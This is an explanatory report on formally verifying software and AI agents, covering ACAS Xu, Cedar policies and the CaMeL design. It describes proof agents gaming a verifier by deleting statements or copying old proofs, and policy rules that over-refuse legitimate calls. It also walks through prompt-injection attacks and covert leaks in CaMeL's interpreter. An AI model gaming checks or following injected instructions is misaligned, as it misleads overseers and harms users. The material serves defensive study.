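DeepMind's researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the code they analysed. This result is ambiguous, because a specification too weak to expose bugs can also yield a proof. To check whether theirs was strong enough, they reintroduced two long-fixed bugs in test binaries. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated a security theorem.

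Putting a known fault back into the payment gate could have revealed the gap in the company's first specification. Suppose the company knew that a supplier had once received ten times the approved sum, and reintroduced that fault to test the specification. The faulty gate would still have satisfied the specification, so the company would have known to add the amount to it.

The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* and UA.News describe the check differently, as an analysis of older versions of Signal that the system could not verify. The difference matters because a failed proof is only weak evidence of a bug. DeepMind's agents proved that the security property is false for the altered program, so that program is insecure under the specification.

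The method resembles two others. Cremers and colleagues checked that their model of WPA2 reproduced the known attacks, and Fonseca and colleagues deleted safeguards from a verified server to see whether the proof still succeeded. An advantage of historical bugs is that real programmers made them. But they are also the bugs that specification writers most likely had in mind, so catching them is weaker evidence that the specification would catch mistakes nobody has made yet.

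Two successes are also too few to show that the specification catches most bugs. Even if the two were a random sample of the bugs that matter, the result is compatible at the 95% level with a specification that misses more than three-quarters of such bugs. A specification that catches each bug with probability p catches both with probability p², which is 0.05 when p is about 0.22. To support a catch rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level, the researchers would have had to restore 59 bugs and catch them all. EconoTimes reports that both bugs violated symbolic theorems, so the check did not directly test the computational specifications, which contain most of the properties.

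### Choosing what to prove when proofs are cheap

The DeepMind researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson as "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also described writing specifications against real code as a stress test for the literature.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that verification now takes less effort. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system that writes proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust. It produced a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, and verified a widely available implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 that had no proof before. Neither required changes to the executable code, and the work took hours. That excludes the time people spent supplying the contracts for the library's main functions and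 a trusted library to build on. The curve25519-dalek proof covers the portable backend but not the SIMD ones.

In principle, results like this could replace some of the contracts that AlphaProof Code assumes. Combining the two proofs would take further work, because this one is a Verus proof about Rust source code and AlphaProof Code's is a Lean proof about a binary.

CryptoProver also includes safeguards against its own agents. An agent told to make a verifier report success can delete the statement it was supposed to prove, edit a contract, alter the tools or copy an old proof from the project's history. The system therefore runs eight checks on each result, including checks for these four shortcuts, and the agents work in a sandbox that excludes the reference proof. These measures address the worry about language models that generate proofs until one passes, but they cannot detect a contract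 that people wrote incorrectly.

Another approach uses existing fuzzing harnesses instead of a new specification. A harness is a short program that feeds inputs to a library and often checks the results. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which takes a harness and proves that for every input below 64 megabytes it ends normally, with no memory errors or failed checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. If the harness compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the proof also shows that decompression recovers the original data. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq and, according to *Pre-QED*, needs essentially no manual review.

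This extends the result from a sample of test runs to all inputs up to the limit, but only for the exact calls the harness makes. A harness that gave each libcrux backend only its own data to read would pass despite the endianness bug, and the proof would confirm that pass for every input below 64 megabytes.

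## ACAS Xu: proofs about a neural network that gives collision-avoidance advice

The proofs described so far are about programs that people wrote. An AI agent's choices come from a neural network, whose behavior depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training. If developers could prove that the network itself never chooses a harmful action, they would have less need for a control around it. One of the most studied attempts to prove a network safe concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

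### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft (the ownship) how to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

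Each network takes five numbers as input:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses which network to run based on two other quantities, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values). That network then scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

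Each network has 300 units in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

### How Reluplex proves a property

One property that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder flying straight at the ownship. It covers every input that satisfies these conditions:

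- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, so the intruder is almost directly ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so the intruder is flying almost directly towards the ownship.
- The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

For all such inputs, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score.

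Reluplex, an SMT solver, searches for an input within these limits that gives clear of conflict the lowest score. If each unit were fixed as active or inactive, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, could settle the question quickly. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90.

A network with two units shows how a solver can avoid trying every combination. Its input is x and its output is

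y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so y must be between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the property, so the solver splits the problem on the first unit:

1. If the first unit is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then −x is not positive, so the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1.
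2. If the first unit is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. The first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations of states, but the solver had to check only two cases because fixing the first unit's state also determined the second's. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

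Reluplex also postpones splitting. It temporarily allows a unit to have the wrong output for its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits only on units it has had to repair repeatedly. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

The head-on property held for all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Other properties were harder to prove. One about a distant, slow intruder took more than four days for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

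Two properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The other failure revealed a discrepancy with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Someone must therefore still decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the property.

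### Collisions despite the proofs

These properties each concern a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft together, which engineers call closed-loop analysis, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They made favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that a computer could simply run the network on each grid point instead of reasoning about its units. The analysis then works backwards from a collision, which they define as the aircraft being within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation:

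1. Divide all collision states into small regions, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
2. For each region, compute the states one second earlier from which a given advisory leads into it.
3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep the ones where it really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, in which case the region is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.
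5. If an encounter leads to a collision, replay it on the original system without rounding.

This usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed that the collision also occurred in the original system. In one case, the ownship was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back toward that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder had passed from −π to π, two very different numbers for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

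The fault here was in the property that was proved, which is one of the five places where a proved system can fail. The proofs about single advisories remain valid, but nobody had proved that the aircraft avoid each other. That property cannot be stated in terms of the network alone, because it requires a model of the aircraft's motion. The payment gate's first specification was limited in the same way, since it could not refer to a sum that the model did not record. Further formal analysis found the fault, and running the original system confirmed it.

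Random testing could have found some of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. For aircraft whose altitudes were converging, they found an average of 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. The simulations were also misleading about when the system is dangerous. In the converging case, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 343 feet per second, while the formal analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second.

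Bak and Tran proved safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the system with rounded inputs. They suggest that engineers could build the rounding into the real system, with a small loss in performance. The proof would then apply to that system under the same assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

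Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such differences. They used networks that classify small images, not the ACAS Xu networks. The property was robustness, meaning that no image within a set distance of a given image receives a different classification. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just reports that the network is robust around it.
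2. Use the verifier to find a nearby image that comes very close to a different classification.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image and run the network on each version, until the classification changes.

Researchers tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the same network calculations, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. Every implementation failed in at least eight of its 64 cases, and one that uses a faster but less accurate method failed in 32.

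The fault lies mainly in the code, which does not compute what the model describes. The verifier, which is part of the trusted base, also makes its own rounding errors. Testing found these failures, but the testers needed the verifier to find where to look, because random images would rarely fall so close to the boundary between two classifications.

Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness over a slightly larger distance than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, especially if an attacker supplies the network. They built networks that magnify tiny rounding errors and caused a second, more conservative verifier to give wrong results. A sound proof has to allow for rounding in the specific implementation that will run, or the network has to use numbers coarse enough to eliminate the error. Reluplex is also vulnerable because it uses floating-point arithmetic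 for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The best tools now compute bounds for many cases at once on graphics processors, and split a case when its bounds are too loose, as in the two-unit example. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time limit for an ACAS Xu property was 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex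 had needed hours for some of them.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified for it cover only small changes to the pixels of particular images. The competition also includes two small vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16 and over two million times as many as either vision transformer.

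The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. One new tool had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug, while α,β-CROWN had one. To catch tools that report false proofs, the organisers now include problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. They eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks Lean proofs. Until the tools do this, the whole verifier is part of the trusted base.

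### Stating a property for a language model

Faster verifiers might eventually close much of the gap in size, but developers would still have to specify what to prove, which is the harder problem for a language model. The head-on property is easy to specify because the network's inputs are physical quantities with known units and its outputs are five scores with fixed meanings. Nobody has a comparable formula for "never obey instructions hidden in an email", because the same sentence can be a hidden instruction or a legitimate request that the user forwarded, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted.

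One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, shows what kind of property researchers can currently state. Some of the problems concern people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers generate variations of a question with the same meaning, convert them too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property to prove is that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

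A proof of this covers infinitely many points, but a rephrased question may fall outside the box, and a point inside may correspond to a sentence with a different meaning or to no sentence at all. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Language models can help to write formal properties, but they often get the meaning wrong. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that leading models can translate requirements into temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, with more than 90% of the formulas well formed, but many of the formulas do not express the intended property. Amster and Baker (2026) address the same problem for program properties in *claimcheck*. One language model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same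 thing. This can catch a mistranslation, but only if the original requirement was clear enough to compare.

Even if each of an agent's outputs satisfied a correct property, the problem that Bak and Tran found would remain, because an agent acts repeatedly and a series of steps that each look acceptable can cause harm. Bak and Tran could describe two aircraft with a few equations of motion, but an agent's surroundings include websites, other programs and people, which are harder to model. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" depend on modelling these surroundings well enough to prove something about them. The payment gate avoids most of this difficulty because its specification covers only approvals, payees and amounts.

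## Cedar: a proved policy language for the tool calls of agents

The payment gate's rule had only three clauses, so a programmer could write it directly into the gate. A company with many agents and tools can instead write its rules in a separate policy language and have one program evaluate them all. Developers can then prove properties of that program once, and those properties hold for every policy. Cedar is one such language. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, created it for authorization (deciding who may do what to which resource) and released it as open source.

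### A policy for refunds

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It specifies a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and it can add conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives this example for an agent's refund tool, with the resource's long identifier shortened here:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
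  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The symbol && means "and". Cedar decides each request as follows:

1. If any forbid policy matches the request, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit policy matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Suppose this is the company's only policy, and an agent working for John requests a refund of $450. The principal, action and resource match, the username is John, and 450 is less than 500, so Cedar allows the refund. If the agent requests $500, the last condition fails because 500 is not less than 500. No permit policy matches, so Cedar denies the request by default. If the company then forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, Cedar also denies a $450 refund on a four-month-old order, even though the permit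 policy still matches.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy whose evaluation causes an error, for example because the author misspelled an attribute. Ignoring a broken permit policy can only lead to refusals, but ignoring a broken forbid policy can let through a request its author wanted to stop. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks policies in advance against a schema, which describes the data that requests may contain.

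### Between the agent and its tools

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could attach policies to the service's gateway, which intercepts traffic between agents and tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes what the gateway does with each tool call:

1. It reads the user's identity from a login token and makes the user the principal.
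2. It makes the tool's name the action and the gateway itself the resource.
3. It puts the tool's arguments, such as an order number and an amount, into the context.
4. It asks Cedar for a decision and forwards the call only if Cedar allows it.

The language model can't change the token, but it writes the arguments. If hidden instructions make John's agent request a $5,000 refund, the policy stops it, but the policy would allow a $450 refund on the wrong order because it has no condition about which order is refunded. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds that the gateway hides from the agent any tool that the policies would always refuse.

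The gateway controls only the calls that go through it. An agent that also had a password for the refund system could bypass the policy, just as the second payment route bypassed the payment gate.

Cedar also evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. An agent could therefore evade a limit on refunds by splitting a large refund into small ones, as it could split a bill at the payment gate. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions about earlier calls, such as a prior approval or a running total. AWS's AgentCore documentation describes how to use Dogwood.

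### A model in Lean and a program in Rust

Cedar's developers write the main components twice, once in Lean and once in Rust. The Lean version is a short, readable model that they can prove theorems about, while the Rust version runs in production and has optimisations and helpful error messages. The Lean models total 1,673 lines and the Rust program totals 15,693, including a 4,114-line parser that has no Lean counterpart.

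Disselkoen and colleagues proved these properties of the models:

- Any matching forbid policy leads to a denial.
- Without a matching permit policy, the request is denied.
- Every allowed request matches some permit policy.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference.
- When Cedar selects only the policies relevant to a request, to save time, it reaches the same decision as with all of them.
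- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as a comparison between a number and a user.
- Every function finishes.

The first three follow almost directly from the definition of the model, which allows a request exactly when at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. Proofs about the validator are much harder and account for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. They matter for security because a forbid policy that causes a type error has no effect.

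All these theorems are about the Lean models. The developers considered running code generated from Lean in production, but few programmers know Lean, and debugging would have meant tracing faults through generated C. They also considered proving the Rust program correct, but in 2024 they judged that the available tools could not yet handle it. CryptoProver's proofs about an unmodified Rust library suggest that such proofs have since become more realistic, at least for some kinds of code.

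Cedar's developers compare the Lean and Rust versions by differential testing. A fuzzer generates a policy, some data and a request, gives them to both programs, and reports any difference in the result. The Lean authorizer is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust one. The developers run each test for six hours a day, which usually covers millions of inputs.

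Most of the difficulty is in generating useful inputs. If the fuzzer chose policies and data independently, most policies would refer to attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. So the fuzzer first generates a schema, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data. Even so, in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false". Another generator added later reduced the figure to 9.7%.

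### Four bugs from proofs and 21 from tests

By early 2024, the developers had found four bugs through proofs and 21 through tests. The four found through proofs were all in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs, and the developers found it because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function finishes. The tests had missed it because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. The developers found the other three while trying to prove the validator sound.

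Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Lean and Rust versions. In one, the two programs measured the length of a text in different units, as the proved versions of leftpad did. The developers eventually removed the feature because it confused users. Four others concerned internet addresses. For example, the Rust version accepted numbers in octal, where 010 means eight. A program that reads 010.0.0.1 in octal and one that ignores the leading zero would apply the same rule to different computers. In another case, the Lean version wrongly rejected a standard abbreviation that the Rust version accepted.

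The remaining 11 bugs came from tests of the Rust code alone. Eight were in the parser and the formatter, which tidies the text of a policy. The tests wrote a policy out as text, read it back in and checked that nothing had changed. Proofs could not have found these eight, because neither component had a formal model. In the other three, the validator accepted a policy that then caused a type error. The developers found these before they finished the soundness proof, so the 21-to-4 split between testing and proof partly reflects the order of the work, as well as how much more code the tests covered.

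Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed, including the validator that ran forever. Two were in the parser and involved malformed policies, which the fuzzer never generated. The most worrying was in the Rust version of "in", the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which a rule forbidding interns from doing something would depend on. The theorems about the model could not catch this error because it was in the Rust code, and the tests missed it because the fuzzer had not generated an input that exposed it.

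### Checking one policy

This work supports the claim that Cedar evaluates policies according to the language's definition. A correct Cedar program would enforce even a policy that permits everything, so a company also needs to know whether its refund policy has a particular property, such as never allowing a refund above $1,000, and whether the policy expresses the rule the company intended.

An SMT solver can check the property by searching for an allowed request with an amount above $1,000. The policy allows only amounts below $500, so no such request exists and the property holds for every request.

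Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a similar tool in August for CEL (Common Expression Language), which engineers use to write rules about, for example, what may run on a company's servers. In one example, an engineer writes this condition and expects it to be true for every request (the symbol || means "or"):

port > 1024 || port <= 80

The condition fails for every port from 81 to 1,024. Google's tool returns port 81 as a counterexample. Another is port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An engineer who tried only ports 80 and 8080 would have missed the failure. Random tests would work well here, because 944 of the 65,536 possible ports fail, so 200 random tests would hit one about 95% of the time. The solver is more useful when failures are rarer.

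It can also compare two versions of a rule. Suppose a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only, and an AI agent shortens it to

is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The solver finds the difference and returns a request on port 443 outside production.

The tool searches nested data, such as lists within lists, only to a depth that the user sets, so Google's promise of "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" is too strong for such data. The tool reports a result as inconclusive if a possible violation depends on a function it cannot interpret.

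A faulty translation from a policy to the formula given to the solver could also hide a violation. Torlak (2026) proved in *SymCert* that Cedar's translation is correct. The proofs cover five checks, including whether a set of policies denies everything and whether two sets allow the same requests. If the solver itself is correct, any property that a check reports as holding does hold, and any counterexample it reports is real.

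The second guarantee took extra work because solvers can return impossible situations. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver returned an answer in which a category of courses was its own ancestor. SymCert repairs such answers before it reports them.

Writing the proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. The components took 158 hours to write and 505 to prove, but the five checks then took one working day. AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it daily against the Lean version, so here too the proofs cover a model rather than the program itself. Google mentions no comparable proof for the CEL tool in its announcement.

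### From written rules to formal ones

As with the ACAS Xu networks, a person has to judge what a counterexample means. If the engineer wanted to block ports 81 to 1,024, the CEL rule is right, and the only mistake was expecting it to always be true.

AWS's documentation gives the refund policy's requirement as "$500 or less", but the condition is amount < 500, so Cedar denied the refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless in this case, but it casts some doubt on AWS's argument that people without technical training can read and check Cedar policies, because this policy is only a few lines long.

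AgentCore's automatic checks would probably not catch it either. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The service then checks that the policy refers to real tools and arguments, and a solver looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, such as a customer being in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. (AWS customers can skip the solver's checks.) These proofs find some translation errors, as AWS says, but a policy with < 500 passes all of them because it allows some refunds and denies others. None of the checks compares the policy with the English sentence, so a pass doesn't show that the translation was faithful.

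One partial remedy would be to have two people or two language models translate the sentence independently, then use a solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. If one translation used `< 500` and the other `<= 500`, the solver would return a refund of exactly $500 as a counterexample, and the company could decide which translation it meant. As in differential testing, this check would miss any error that both translations share.

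*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often translation fails. Its system uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules about tool calls, and ordinary code then checks the rules against the list of tools. The model turned a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

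These checks find rules that cannot work. To find rules that work but are too strict, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations of an unprotected agent and looked for rules that would have refused legitimate calls. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful tasks. The replay does not test for rules that are too weak.

They then tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Without the rules, 234 of the airline agent's 353 calls that changed data violated the policy. With them, 3 of 116 did, and the number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. In retail, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls to 40 of 582. However, these counts depend on how the policy is interpreted when it is formalized. Under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation, the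 airline agent's violation rate without the rules is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on a banking agent succeeded in 46.5% of trials without the rules and in none of 288 with them. In eight of the 288, though, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. The rules also reduced the share of ordinary banking tasks the agent completed from 79.2% to 70.8%. In a set of travel tasks, the rules allowed an attacker's calendar entry because one rule was weaker than the clause it came from. The automatic checks had missed this translation error, and only the attack exposed it.

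Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, add a solver. A language model drafts policies from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and recorded failures. The solver then looks for a situation r and a decision v for which

the policies give v in situation r, and v violates a safety requirement.

The policies take effect only if no such pair exists for any requirement and an administrator confirms them. Zhang and colleagues report that ActGov consistently reduced successful prompt injections on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks while the agents remained useful.

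The proof covers decisions about r, a short record of facts about the tool call. Software fills in some of these facts from structured data, but a language model supplies others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets that wrong, a proved policy will make the wrong decision. The model is therefore part of the trusted base, even though it may have to read text that an attacker wrote.

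Some written rules depend on facts that the tool call does not contain. For example, an airline may require that a customer confirm a booking after seeing a full summary. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classify about two-thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy as procedural rules of this kind. They accept that solvers and argument checks are sound for the rules these tools can express, but point out that the tools either ignore the conversation or search it for keywords, and a keyword search fails when a customer uses different words.

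PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the conversation and the written policy before each call that would change data. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, which generates fixed checks on a call's arguments. The table shows the percentage of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
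| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

ToolGuard lowered two of the scores because it blocked legitimate changes. With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused in all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. Because there were only 50 tasks, the gains for individual agents are uncertain, but the pooled results support an overall improvement.

No proof covers PolicyGuard's decisions, which are also slower. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it increased average running time by 74%, whereas their compiled rules take microseconds. A company could use Cedar to enforce the $500 limit and a language model to judge whether the customer agreed, but the proof would then cover only the limit.

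## CaMeL: a design that limits what injected instructions can do

Cedar evaluates a tool call by its arguments but has no record of where they came from, so it treats an email address that an attacker planted in a document the same as one the user typed. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records the origin of every value. It also prevents text that an agent reads from adding steps to the agent's plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison attributes the design to Google DeepMind and welcomes it after two and a half years of little progress against prompt injection.

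### One request, step by step

CaMeL is a version of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts: a privileged language model that plans the work, a quarantined one that reads untrusted data, and an interpreter that runs the plan.

Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to Priya. Her address is in Tuesday's meeting notes." Everyone who attended the meeting can edit the notes. In simplified form, CaMeL handles the request as follows:

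1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = read_file("tuesday-notes")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Priya's address?", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the text of the notes as untrusted. The privileged model never sees this text.
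3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can only return a value. The address inherits the label of the notes.
4. The interpreter reads the budget and labels it with the people who may see it, in this case the finance team.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be allowed to read the attachment. If the check fails, it can block the email or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm.

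An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to forward every file in the folder. The quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it can only return text, and only one line of the program sends anything. The attacker could instead replace Priya's address with his own. Without the policy, the program would then run as planned and send him the budget. The policy would block this because the attacker isn't on the finance team.

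A stricter policy could require the address to come from a trusted source. But it would also block the legitimate request, because Priya's real address comes from the same editable file.

### What the design guarantees

The first protection, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, keeps the agent's tool calls within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. The second protection is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

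Both assume that the interpreter works correctly, that the labels and policies are right, and that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object to the last assumption because an attacker may persuade a user to paste in a harmful prompt. The interpreter checks only tool calls, so other mechanisms, such as a monitor of system calls, must control what a tool then does on the computer.

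The guarantee also offers little protection if the plan is too broad. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an example when they reran CaMeL without its policies. A task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose the tools and have the agent do almost anything without departing from its plan.

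The argument for CaMeL's guarantee is in prose and does not include a machine-checked proof. Garby and colleagues point out that the design has no soundness theorem and that its creators called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

### Leaks in the prototype and a later proof

Garby and colleagues also found faults in the prototype's interpreter. One involves branches that do not run, a problem Fenton described in 1974. Suppose a program sets a flag to false, then changes it to true if a secret account balance is above some threshold. If the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter labels the flag as secret. Otherwise, the assignment never runs and the flag keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the balance is not above the threshold.

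Another fault is in the code around the interpreter, where an ordinary Python loop lets the privileged model try again after a failed attempt. The interpreter doesn't track what this loop reveals. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so twenty attempts could reveal a number below a million. A third fault made an untrusted value count as trusted once it was inserted into a longer text.

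It is less clear how easily an attacker could exploit these leaks, because the privileged model writes its first program before it sees any untrusted data. But error messages from failed attempts reach the model, and CaMeL censors them without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues then designed their own language for agents, LLMbda, and proved in Lean that it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs start with inputs that differ only in secret data, someone who sees only the public results cannot tell the runs apart. Because language models' outputs are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of results rather than individual results.

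The theorem makes an exception for runs that do not finish, including those that a policy check stops. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, then

distance between their public results ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2,

where 0 means identical probabilities. With failure rates of 10% and 20%, the distance is at most 0.15.

The proofs cover the LLMbda interpreter that runs the agent, and they hold whatever text the language model returns. They do not apply to CaMeL's own interpreter. The trusted base includes the code that contacts the language model over the network, and developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

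A proof assistant can also confirm that an attack works. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) presents case studies of language-model agents in Isabelle, with proofs of both the attacks and the fixes. The proofs of the fixes take 140 to 296 lines per case study because they reuse a general theorem, while the proofs of the attacks take 318 to 629 because they have to go through a particular agent's runs.

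### FIDES and a weaker secrecy property

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL's privileged model writes a whole program in advance, whereas FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one.

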